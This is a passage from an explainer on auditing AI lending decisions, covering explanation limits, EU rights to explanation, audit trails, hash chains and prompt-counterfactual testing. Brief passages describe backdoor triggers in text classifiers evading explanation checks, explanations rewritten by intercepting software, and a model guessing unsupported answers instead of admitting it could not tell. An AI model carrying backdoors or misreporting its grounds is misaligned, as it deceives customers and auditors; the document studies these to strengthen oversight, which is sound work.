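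For counterfactuals, the result depends on whether the company reports the nearest case that gets a different decision or just any such case. The nearest one is always informative, because every case closer to the applicant must get the same decision as the applicant. Any other counterfactual reveals only the decision on one more case, and if the model could be arbitrarily complex, its decisions on the rest of the sample could still be anything. The lender's statement about £74,000 is a counterfactual of this second kind. According to Günther and colleagues, so are the counterfactuals that practical software produces, since it searches for a close case without guaranteeing that it has found the closest.

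Günther and colleagues prove that gradient explanations, SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals remain uninformative about sufficiently complex models after any finite number of explanations. Their standard is strict, though, because they count an explanation as informative only if it rules something out with certainty. A thousand harmless answers are good evidence that harmful answers are rare, even though they don't rule one out. The paper leaves such probabilistic evidence to future work.

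In their positive results, explanations become informative if the recipient also knows that the model is simple, or that its decisions can't change too abruptly between similar cases. A company could add such a guarantee, but it would be hard to make for a language model that can change its answer when someone reorders the options.

### What carries over to chatbots

All these theorems concern models that always give the same output for the same input, and most concern yes-or-no decisions. Günther and colleagues explicitly leave text and language models to future research.

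The single-query result doesn't carry over to language models, because they aren't linear classifiers and nobody has an agreed way to measure the distance between prompts. Random testing still works if the auditor fixes the random seed or compares rates over many runs. Otherwise the model would seem sensitive to every change in the prompt. With the probabilities from the mortgage example, two runs of an identical prompt give different words about 49% of the time, since $1-(0.665^2+0.245^2+0.09^2)\approx0.49$.

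The argument about choosing among explanations carries over best to generative AI because it doesn't depend on a yes-or-no answer. If the bank explains BankGPT's advice with SHAP, it has to decide which parts of the assembled prompt SHAP may vary. If it keeps the system prompt fixed, even a correct SHAP calculation will attribute the advice entirely to the remaining text, such as the customer's own words, even if a hidden instruction to promote the product had a large effect. Written reasons give the bank even more choice, since it could generate 20 explanations and show the customer the most reassuring one.

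The bank wouldn't need the model to write the explanation. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which software between a financial assistant and its web page intercepts and rewrites the explanation without changing the model's calculations.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) provides some experimental evidence from language models that sort texts into categories. The researchers tried to detect planted triggers, pieces of text that make a model give a label chosen by an attacker, by checking whether the text being classified supported the model's written explanation. In one test, on news stories, they also trained the model to give explanations that looked well supported. Between 46% and 63% of attacks still succeeded against an improved check, set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of clean stories. Explanations that quoted the text exactly were not necessarily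 reliable either, because the quoted passage could contain the trigger. The researchers concluded that the check might help people decide which cases to review but was too weak to block attacks automatically.

It is uncertain whether the bounds on pooled cases apply to chatbots. The lower bound assumes continuous measurements, such as a person's exact weight, so two cases almost never match. Prompts are made of tokens, and many customers may send the same short question, in which case pooling their cases would help them. But an assembled prompt that includes a long conversation, a stored profile and several retrieved pages will rarely closely match another customer's. Even when two prompts do match, each customer has seen only one random draw from the output distribution.

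A written reason also gives outsiders less to check than an anchor does. "Because you wanted low monthly payments" specifies neither a region nor a rule. To test it, the customers would have to decide what it implies for other people, for example that the assistant recommends variable rates less often to those who don't mention low payments. If the pooled answers contradicted that prediction, the bank could reply that it never made the prediction.

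## What are explanations of single outputs good for, and what does the law ask for?

Customers who can't check a bank's explanation against other people's cases can often check it against what they know about themselves. Suppose a lender says it refused a mortgage because of two missed credit card payments. An applicant who has never owned a credit card knows that something is wrong. Statistics about the whole system don't help applicants find such errors. If 99% of the lender's refusals are correct, about 100 of every 10,000 refused applicants should have got a loan, but no applicant can tell from this figure whether they are among the 100.

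According to Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a refused applicant can use the main reasons for a decision to check the facts behind it, decide whether to appeal and see what to change before applying again. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to state their specific reasons for refusing an applicant, including for a mortgage.

These reasons can also help an auditor. If 50 people complain that they were told they had missed payments when they hadn't, the auditor has good grounds to suspect a faulty data source and knows where to look. But people rarely complain about errors that seem to favour them. The BankGPT customer had no reason to object to the recommended mortgage until underwriting found it unsuitable, so an auditor relying on complaints about refusals could miss that kind of failure.

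### The comparison with human decision-makers

Debevoise is a law firm, and its article is a legal argument, not a test of any system. It responds to people who think generative AI is too opaque for decisions about loans or jobs. In Debevoise's view, they underestimate how much anyone can know about an AI decision and overestimate how much anyone knows about a human one. It distinguishes five kinds of explainability:

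- **Process:** what the people and the software each did, including the prompts and any human approval.
- **Design:** the model's purpose, training and main features.
- **Data:** what data the company used to train and run the model.
- **Rationale:** the main factors behind a particular decision.
- **Model:** how the model's internal mechanisms produced the output.

A loan officer can't offer the equivalent of model explainability. The officer may not know how much a gloomy view of the economy counted, or why the applicant's income from a second job seemed unreliable. The law requires the officer to give only the main reasons for the decision. Debevoise concludes that most generative AI decisions can already be explained to the standard we expect of people.

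The complaint about a double standard is fair, because people also give confident reasons that did not cause their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson's experiments showed. But Debevoise doesn't show where an AI system's rationale would come from. It writes that a language model's own account of an output "almost certainly won't be accurate". That is too pessimistic, given Mayne and colleagues' results, but it means Debevoise itself rules out the easiest source. In its example of a tool that scores CVs, Debevoise assumes that the tool can identify the two factors that weighed most heavily. For a language model, identifying those factors is the difficult part, and a bank would have to do it with removal tests on the saved prompt.

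In one respect, a bank can explain a model's decision better than a loan officer's, because it can change the stated income and rerun the same case a thousand times. A loan officer asked to reconsider the case would still remember the original file.

In other respects, the comparison favours the officer, because a person's reason also works as a commitment. If an officer refuses a loan because repayments would exceed 40% of income, a manager can expect the officer to apply the same rule to the next applicant, and can ask questions if the officer breaks it. A model's stated reason does not guarantee that its next answer will follow the same rule. In the driving dilemma, for example, GPT-5.2 did not follow the principle it had stated.

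If a bank has 50 loan officers with equal workloads, one officer's bad habit affects 2% of applications, whereas a fault in a single model that handles them all can affect every applicant in a similar position. A well-run bank also does more than ask its officers for their reasons: it reviews samples of their files and compares their approval rates. Holding AI to the human standard would therefore mean keeping these checks on many decisions as well as giving each applicant a reason.

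### What the EU's highest court expects

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked why, Dun & Bradstreet supplied a score that showed very good credit standing, and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was wrong, because the actual assessment had found CK unable to afford €10 a month. The explanation was useless for understanding the refusal, but its conflict with the outcome was good evidence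 that something was wrong.

The CJEU ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used, and it is required even if the system is complex. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

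The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a bank would be taking a risk if it passed on a chatbot's stated reasons without testing them. If the system samples its answers, an accurate counterfactual would also have to describe a change in the chance of approval rather than a certain result.

The right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU interprets this broadly. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under a 2023 ruling a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. BankGPT's affordability estimates might therefore count if loan officers nearly always followed them. Its advice about which mortgage to choose probably wouldn't, since the customer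 still chooses.

CK's case also shows how hard it is to verify an explanation of one person's score without evidence about many others. The Austrian court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the formula and the value it gave to each of her details. To let her check these, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule.

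The CJEU did not order the company to give CK such a list. It ruled that a company wanting to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This arrangement is sensible because the customer gets an explanation short enough to use, and an official who has seen more of the evidence can check whether it is true.

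### Why individual rights are a weak check on a system

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to explanation was unlikely to fully remedy harm done by algorithms. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that information about a system gives people control over it. Most people lack the time, money or expertise to use that information.

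CK's case supports them, because few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for so many years. A court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and its decision became final. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce it, saying the company had already disclosed enough. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the first judgment, and sent the case back to the court in Vienna.

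A person who gets a true explanation may still not see a harm that affects a whole group. Suppose a lender requires an income of £35,000 from women and £30,000 from men. A woman who earns £32,000 asks why it refused her and learns that £35,000 would have been enough. The explanation is true and useful, but it gives her no reason to suspect discrimination. A comparison with men on similar incomes would reveal it. So would a counterfactual that changed only her sex, but the lender has no incentive to volunteer one.

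Edwards and Veale saw more promise in parts of the GDPR that make companies examine their systems before anyone complains, such as impact assessments and certification. They also doubted that the GDPR contained a right to explanation. That doubt is weaker now that the CJEU has recognised a "genuine right" to one, but their point about the burden on individuals still holds.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) offers the best reply. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, sees an individual explanation as the start of enforcement. A consumer would ask for an explanation and take it to a regulator if it suggested that the company had broken the rules. The regulator would receive better-founded complaints, and the risk of such complaints would discourage companies from using unfair criteria.

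This would help with errors that consumers can recognise. But BEUC also hopes that explanations could reveal whether a company used biased data or failed to validate its system. The reasons for one refusal don't show either. A company would have to add the results of its tests on many people to the explanation, which would then be closer to an audit report.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, creates a second right to explanation. The text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which includes the amendments made in July 2026, sets these conditions:

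- **Who may ask:** anyone subject to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- **Whom they ask:** the deployer, meaning the organisation that used the AI system to make the decision.
- **Which systems it covers:** "high-risk" systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, called Annex III, apart from those in critical infrastructure.
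- **What they get:** "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The BankGPT complaint might still fall outside Article 86, because the assistant gave advice and the customer acted on it. A customer would have a much stronger claim if a loan officer had refused them a loan because of BankGPT's affordability estimate.

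Even that customer might not learn why BankGPT produced its estimate. Read literally, Article 86 covers the main elements of the bank's decision, not the causes of the model's output. The bank could reply, "We refused because repayments would take 45% of your income, a figure our assistant calculated." This describes the system's role and the main reason for the refusal, but not how the assistant arrived at 45%. In Debevoise's terms, Article 86 requires process and rationale explainability, but probably not model explainability.

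The article also doesn't apply where other EU law provides the same right. BEUC takes this to mean that the article won't apply where the GDPR right does. It would then mainly add coverage of decisions that people make with substantial help from AI. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that the European Commission and the EU's data protection board were still preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact.

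### Does Article 86 apply yet?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the European Parliament and Council adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed many of the AI Act's rules. The main requirements for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the previous dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The official explanation on EUR-Lex is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

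Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date.

People may not be able to use the right yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the legislators amended the start dates article by article and chose not to change the date for this right.

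The bank's argument seems stronger, partly because of another amendment, the new Article 111(2). If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the amendment could leave a refused applicant without an Article 86 right against a bank's existing system even in 2028. The applicant's right would then depend largely on whether a new model or a rewritten system prompt counts as a significant change of design. The GDPR right has no such gap, so for now it is the safer basis for a request.

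### Logs, tests and monitoring

The AI Act also requires some evidence to be produced even if nobody requests it. The table compares these duties with the two rights to explanation. The dates shown are those for Annex III systems.

| Provision | What it requires | Claims it mainly serves | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An explanation of how an automated decision used a person's data | Case | Already applies |
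| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements | Case | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Article 12 | Systems that can record events automatically | Case | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers keep the logs they control | Case | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 9 and 15 | Risk management, testing, accuracy and robustness | System | 2 December 2027 |
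| Article 26(5) | Deployers monitor the system in use | System | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 72 | Providers collect and analyse data on performance after release | System | 2 August 2026 on paper |

Logs can show what happened in one conversation, and an auditor can estimate how often something happens by counting across thousands of them. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers must normally keep logs for at least six months. That could be too short for a mortgage customer who discovers a problem a year later, though banks must keep their logs as part of their financial records, which other rules may require them to keep for longer. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so a bank that uses another company's model may never hold the provider's evidence.

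Article 9 requires developers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. A threshold such as a maximum of one unsuitable recommendation per thousand conversations is a system claim. According to the recitals of the 2026 regulation, the requirements for high-risk systems address risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy, most of which become visible only across many outputs.

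What will count as adequate testing is still unsettled. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, the one on how providers manage quality within their organisations.

Deployers must keep monitoring a system after release. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a serious risk must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. A bank that complies with the internal governance rules of financial services law counts as meeting the general monitoring duty. How closely anyone watches BankGPT's error rate might therefore depend more on banking supervisors than on the AI Act.

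The 2026 regulation also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, appoint independent auditors and order companies to explain the systems it supervises, give access to them and preserve data. These are mainly systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model. That would probably include Grok, but a bank that built its assistant on an outside provider's model would usually answer to a national authority.

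## Can records show how an output came about?

A bank can keep logs for years and still be unable to reconstruct one answer, because the logs leave out a retrieved page or nobody can tell which prompt was in use. Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail to prevent this. It covers a model's life from the collection of training data to the handling of complaints. An audit trail can settle most of the claims about a case that an explanation can't, but only if its entries are complete and true.

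### What the trail contains

Ojewale and colleagues list what organisations should record at each stage.

| Stage | Technical events | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Data sources and licences, filtering steps, training configuration, test results | Approval to start training, exceptions for particular data, the decision to release |
| Choice of base model | Exact version, how the organisation obtained it, licence limits | Intended and excluded uses, the accountable owner |
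| Adaptation and testing | Versions of the dataset, code, prompts and search index, test results | Approval of the dataset, sign-off for release and its conditions |
| Deployment | Live model version, prompt templates, decoding settings, retrieval setup, filters, rollout | The decision to go live, who may change the system or roll it back |
| Monitoring | Usage, changes in behaviour, triggered filters, incidents | Who handled an incident, what they decided and why |

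For BankGPT, the outside provider would hold the first row and the bank the others.

The human decisions come in three forms. An approval permits an action, such as a release. A waiver allows a limited exception to a normal control. An attestation is a signed statement, for instance that the bank has a licence for its data. Each entry records the person responsible, the reasons and the systems covered. Developers' tools already track code and data versions, but they usually omit who approved a change and on what conditions.

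Those conditions matter because a reviewer may be able to spot a breach only by comparing two entries. Suppose the bank's committee approved a pilot for 5% of customers, and an engineer later opened the assistant to 20%. Each entry looks ordinary alone, but together they show that the engineer exceeded the approval. Software can run some of these checks, such as rejecting any release without prior approval. If xAI's servers had automatically logged every change to Grok's prompt, the change of 14 May 2025 would have appeared as a timestamped entry with no matching approval.

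### How the trail works

The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to training scripts, release software and servers write an entry whenever something relevant happens. Staff type in their decisions through a separate tool. The storage layer accepts new entries and makes changes to old ones detectable. Auditors use the third layer to search the entries. BankGPT's reviewers could enter the assistant's identifier and the date of the disputed conversation, and get a timeline of what was live and who had approved it.

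Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version in Python that a developer can add to a common type of training script with a couple of lines of code. They describe the overhead as modest but give no measurements, and they don't report a trial with auditors.

By default, their server component doesn't save the text of a conversation. It stores the response time, short codes computed from the request and the answer, and optionally a preview. This protects customers' privacy, but the bank couldn't recover the assembled prompt from what is stored. To reconstruct one answer, it would need a fuller record kept elsewhere, which the trail can point to.

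### The minimum record of one answer

For the mortgage advice, that fuller record would need at least the following items. The values are invented.

| Item | Entry for this answer | What reviewers can establish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and requester | 4 March, 10:42, a logged-in customer in the pilot | Whether this customer should have had access |
| Assembled prompt | Full text in order, including the system prompt from template 7, earlier messages, the question and the calculator's result | What the model had to work with |
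| Retrieved passages | Search query and text of two catalogue pages, both in the version of 1 March | Whether the rates were current |
| Model version | The provider's dated base model, the bank's fine-tuned version 12 | Which model to run again |
| Decoding settings and seed | Temperature 1, top-p 1, seed 48213, as the server applied them | Whether they can repeat the random draw |
| Filters | Content filter 4 ran and changed nothing, with the text before and after | Whether the customer saw what the model wrote |
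| Human edits | None | Who was responsible for the final wording |

A saved question and answer shows very little about how an output came about. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, warned in 2026 of a "transcript trap". In its example, a company's assistant correctly answers an employee's question about executive pay, using data that the employee had no right to see. The transcript shows the accurate answer but not what the assistant retrieved, whether an access check ran or whether someone bypassed it.

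A transcript is even less informative when a system can act. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, point out that a reply can look harmless whether the system never attempted a forbidden action, attempted one that a control blocked, or completed one without leaving a trace in the reply. They propose ProofWeave, which stores each action with the control's decision and the policy in force at the time.

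Records of human review need similar detail. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors may not show whether a person exercised oversight or who made the final decision. If a loan officer had forwarded BankGPT's advice, the bank would need to know whether the officer had checked it first.

Few published systems save everything a reviewer would need. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), Ren, Zhang and colleagues reviewed studies of AI systems that trade in financial markets, checking whether each recorded five things: time-stamped inputs, the system's stated reasoning, the purpose or authorisation behind each order, the model's version and configuration, and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three. Banks may do better, since they have more reason than research projects to keep such records.

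### Links between records

Reviewers also need to know how the saved items relate to each other. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two AI models the logs of simulated banking agents, which had cited their sources by labels such as "in-3". The models had to work out which record each label meant. In 28 cases, this was impossible without a table that matched labels to records.

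When the researchers withheld the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 should have replied that it couldn't tell, but it made an unsupported claim in 26 of the 28 cases. It happened to be right in 22 of those 26, which makes the guessing hard to notice. With the table, Claude gave a correct and supported answer in 24 cases. A simple program that looked up the labels made no errors in any of the study's 64 cases, so reviewers don't need a language model for this step.

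The arrangement of files also matters. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), an AI auditor examined 44 records of agents that develop trading strategies. When the files were ordered by workflow stage and linked to one another, the auditor found all the evidence it needed, and the researchers could replay all 44 decisions. With the same files unsorted and the same number of lookups, the auditor found 43.2% of the evidence, and the researchers could replay none of the decisions.

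### How a hash chain reveals tampering

A bank under investigation might alter its records. Ojewale and colleagues make such changes detectable with SHA-256, a hash function that turns a text of any length into a 64-character code. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's code from the entry and the previous code.

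A toy version shows how this works. Suppose each entry contains one number, $x_i$. To get the entry's code, $h_i$, multiply the previous code by 31, add the number, divide by 997 and keep the remainder:

$$h_i = (31\,h_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 997$$

The chain starts from an agreed value of 1.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee approves model version 12 | 12 | 31 × 1 + 12 = 43 | 43 |
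| Engineer opens the assistant to 20% of customers | 20 | 31 × 43 + 20 = 1,353 | 356 |
| Engineer switches to prompt template 7 | 7 | 31 × 356 + 7 = 11,043 | 76 |

Suppose someone later changes the 20 to a 5 to hide that the rollout exceeded the pilot. An auditor who recalculates the second code gets 341, but the log contains 356. If the culprit also changes that code to 341, the third code should be 608, but the log contains 76. The culprit therefore has to recalculate every later code to hide one change.

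Someone who controls the log can do that. The new chain, ending in 608, would be internally consistent. The defence is to deposit the latest code somewhere outside the bank's control, such as with its regulator every night. A regulator that held the code 76 would see that the new chain doesn't match.

The same precaution protects the end of the log. If the culprit deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain. Documentation for the logging tool awdit on PyPI, a public collection of Python software, makes this point and notes that the latest entries are the ones a wrongdoer would most want to remove. Ojewale and colleagues say that replaying the chain confirms nobody has truncated the log, but replaying a plain hash chain can confirm this only if the auditor also knows where it should end.

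### Entries that are false or missing from the start

A hash chain protects a false entry just as well as a true one. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports several false or incomplete entries in the logs of its own experiments. The logs listed a temperature of zero for Claude models, although the software had never sent them a temperature. When the software couldn't read a model's decision, it filled in a default one without noting that it had done so. It also rewrote some logs and left the lists of tool results empty. The errors were unintentional, and a hash chain that began after them would have shown the entries as unaltered.

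Missing entries are even harder to notice. In *DFAH-Bench* (2026), Khatchadourian ran two small models 48 times on simple accounting tasks, then deleted either the first tool call or all the tool calls from copies of the records. The shortened records still agreed perfectly with one another and passed a format check. A check for required tools flagged only half of them. A comparison with a separate record, made by the software that ran the tools, flagged all 48.

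The bank could use the same method by having the server that holds the product catalogue keep its own log of which pages BankGPT requested. Reviewers could then compare that log with BankGPT's own record. Ren and colleagues likewise rank evidence from outside a system above the system's own account. In their invented example, a broker's statement shows 2,800 shares where the trading agent's record shows 3,000.

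An independent record can't reveal a conversation that neither system logged. Lupo and colleagues accept that their ledger shows who submitted an entry and whether anyone changed it, but doesn't prove that the entry is true or that every event was recorded.

### AuditWeave and Traccia

Two tools from July 2026 implement parts of this design. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small Python library with six types of entry: sources, retrievals, data transformations, model outputs, decisions and human sign-offs. Each entry links to those it depends on, so a reviewer can start at "recommended a variable rate" and follow the links back to the catalogue page.

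Nakrani also supplies the measurements that Ojewale and colleagues' paper lacks. Recording an entry took about 22 microseconds, negligible next to a model call. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.21 seconds. The software detected all 2,000 random edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings. A hash chain is designed to detect such changes, so this result mainly shows that the software works as intended.

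*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the live system. It describes a platform that records each model and tool call as a timed step, along with human reviews, incidents and the safety filters that ran. The platform can flag a model call that had no filter, and it labels evidence with the relevant articles of the AI Act. The main demonstration uses an invented loan assistant. The paper doesn't measure how complete the records are or how much the software slows a system down, and most of its authors work for Algen.AI, the company behind the product. Neither paper reports a trial in which auditors investigated a real complaint.

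### Proof drills

An organisation may not discover a gap in its records until an investigator asks for them. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes regular drills in which a team picks one recent case where AI influenced the outcome and assembles its full record within a fixed time. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some systems. An independent reviewer then checks whether they can follow the case from beginning to end using the record.

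The file has four parts:

- **What happened:** the input, output, action taken and any human edits, all with times.
- **What was running:** the model version, instructions, main settings and approvals.
- **What the outcome relied on:** the important inputs and where they came from.
- **Who was responsible:** the owner, the checks they made and any changes afterwards.

A supervisor could demand such a file after a complaint. Bouzoukas would treat failure to produce it as a weakness to fix and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing.

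Such a drill would take little effort and would probably reveal badly organised records quickly. The supervisor should choose the case, though, since a bank could otherwise prepare an easy one. One success is also weak evidence about other cases, because a bank that couldn't reconstruct 10% of its cases would still pass a single random drill nine times in ten. A bank could also pass every drill while giving bad advice, because the drills test its records and not the quality of its advice.

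### Replaying a recorded answer

With a complete record, reviewers can also try to replay the answer. Khatchadourian distinguishes two ways. In a live rerun, BankGPT would search today's catalogue, so a different answer might simply reflect new rates. In a controlled replay, it would receive the pages saved on 4 March. Even then, the model might request a page it didn't request before, so reviewers need a rule for what to give it.

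Replays often reach the same decision in different ways. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 invented financial cases. *DFAH-Bench* measures how many runs matched the most common result for their case, leaving out cases with incomplete records.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
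| Tools used, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, their inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Some of these differences are trivial, such as a reworded note to a colleague. Others affect which evidence the model finds. In one case, Claude used the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision in all three runs. But one run searched past cases with a slightly different term and found nothing, while the other two found a relevant record. So even if BankGPT's replay recommends the same mortgage, reviewers need the original record to know which pages the original run consulted.

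A different answer doesn't show that the record is false either, because server load and rounding can change the text even at fixed settings. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to check a record despite this noise. The method runs the recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and checks whether the copy would plausibly have produced each token. It needed no more than 300 tokens to detect almost perfectly that a provider had secretly used a compressed version of the model.

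But the checker needs a trusted copy of the model, which a bank that rents the model over the internet doesn't have. The bank may not have the seed either. Yun and colleagues note that the interface they used for Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no seed setting.

### Privacy and missing parts

Full prompts take up little storage. A prompt of 20,000 words is about 120 kilobytes, so 10,000 answers a day would need 1.2 gigabytes, or about 440 gigabytes a year. Privacy is a greater concern, because the records contain customers' incomes, debts and conversations. Ojewale and colleagues also warn that an employer could use such logs to watch its staff.

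Redaction reduces the risk but can make a replay inaccurate. Naik and colleagues' software can replace an email address with a placeholder before it sends the prompt to the model, so the saved prompt still matches what the model received. But if the bank removed the customer's income only from the saved copy, reviewers would replay a different prompt.

Storing only a hash of the prompt has a similar drawback. The bank could use the hash to confirm that a copy is genuine, but not to recover a lost prompt. Hashing a short item on its own, such as an income, doesn't hide it well, since anyone could hash every plausible income and see which hash matches.

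A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the full record, restrict and log access to it, and put only its hash in the chain. The bank could then delete a customer's data when it no longer had grounds to keep it, and the chain would remain valid. But after the deletion, nobody could reconstruct the answer. In Traccia, the billing plan determines how long raw traces are kept, so under a plan with short retention the evidence might be gone before anyone complains.

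Some parts, such as the provider's own instructions and training data, may never reach the bank. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a provider publish signed references to its private log, with the model's version and hashes of important files. An auditor could later check that the provider hadn't swapped a file, but would still need permission to read it.

### What a timeline can't show

Even a complete trail establishes the order of events but not their causes, as Ojewale and colleagues accept. Suppose it shows that template 7 replaced template 6 the day before the customer received the bad advice. The new template is an obvious possible cause, but the assistant might have given the same advice without it. To find out, the reviewers would have to run the saved prompt many times with each template and compare how often the assistant recommends the unsuitable mortgage.

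## Can an auditor test the whole range of outputs instead?

To learn whether template 7 caused the bad advice, the bank's reviewers would have to compare many outputs. Researchers have developed two general methods for doing this. Prompt-counterfactual explanations identify the parts of a prompt that account for how often a system gives a certain kind of answer. Distribution-based perturbation analysis tests whether a change, such as a new template, affected the answers at all. Both work by sending prompts and reading outputs, so an auditor doesn't need the model's weights.

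### Explaining a rate instead of an answer

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) adapts counterfactual explanations to systems that generate free text. It describes four obstacles and a way around each.

| Obstacle | Solution | For the mortgage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The output is free text, not a yes or no | A second program, called a classifier, scores each output for one characteristic | Does the answer recommend a variable rate? |
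| Older methods treat the input as an unordered set of features, but word order matters in a prompt | Keep the order and divide the text into units, such as words, sentences or documents | Each instruction, catalogue page and customer sentence is a unit |
| The result depends on what replaces a removed unit | Choose a replacement that suits the task, usually underscores | Underscores in place of "I want low monthly payments" |
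| The same prompt gives different outputs | Run it many times, combine the scores and set a threshold | The share of "variable" answers falls below 15% |

They illustrate the last obstacle with GPT-2, an early and weak language model. They ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times and used a classifier to rate each story's sentiment. Most stories were negative, but some were positive. An ordinary counterfactual, such as "without the word 'horrible', the story would have been cheerful", therefore makes little sense, because running the same prompt again could also produce a cheerful story.

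When the researchers removed "horrible" and ran the prompt another 100 times, the average sentiment rose from below zero to above it. A usable explanation is therefore that the average story would be positive without "horrible". But many of the new stories were still negative. If the researchers had asked what would make very negative stories almost disappear, they would have got a different explanation or none, so the explanation has to include the threshold.

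### How the algorithm works

Their algorithm, PCE-1, takes a prompt, a classifier, a threshold and a number of runs.

1. Run the original prompt the chosen number of times and combine the classifier's scores into one figure, such as the share of toxic outputs. Stop if the figure doesn't exceed the threshold, because there is nothing to explain.
2. Mask one unit, run the altered prompt the same number of times and record the new figure. Repeat this for every unit.
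3. Report each unit that brings the figure below the threshold on its own.
4. Test groups of the remaining units, starting with the smallest groups and the most promising units. Report any group that brings the figure below the threshold, and skip every larger group that contains it.
5. Stop after a set number of explanations or a time limit. The researchers used five explanations and 60 seconds.

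The procedure needs a lot of outputs. For a 12-word prompt with 100 runs per version, the original takes 100 outputs and the 12 masked versions take 1,200, or 1,300 in total before the search over groups of words begins. Testing all 66 pairs of words would take another 6,600.

Masking a 20,000-word assembled prompt word by word would take about two million outputs. Goethals and colleagues suggest working from large units to small ones. The reviewers could mask each of 20 passages of 1,000 words, then each of 20 parts of the passage with the largest effect, then each of the 50 words in one part. If a single passage is responsible, this takes 9,100 outputs, including the original 100.

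### What the method found in three tests

Goethals and colleagues tried PCE-1 on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B.

| Characteristic | Prompts | Units | Runs per version | Threshold | Average explanations per prompt, Llama and OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning news stories | Headlines | Words | 10 | 5 in 10 | 3.06 and 4.77 |
| Toxic text | Openings of sentences | Words | 100 | 5 in 100 | 5.00 and 4.43 |
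| Negative stories | Long story prompts | Sentences | 10 | Average of zero | 2.47 and 2.40 |

In the political test, the models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled each story left, centre or right. Given the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", each model wrote a right-leaning story in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "RFK" lowered Llama's count to 3. Masking "Trump" lowered OLMo's count to 0, but masking "to" lowered it almost as far, to 1. The word "to" has no political leaning, so the underscore in the middle of the headline may have led this very small model to write a different kind of text.

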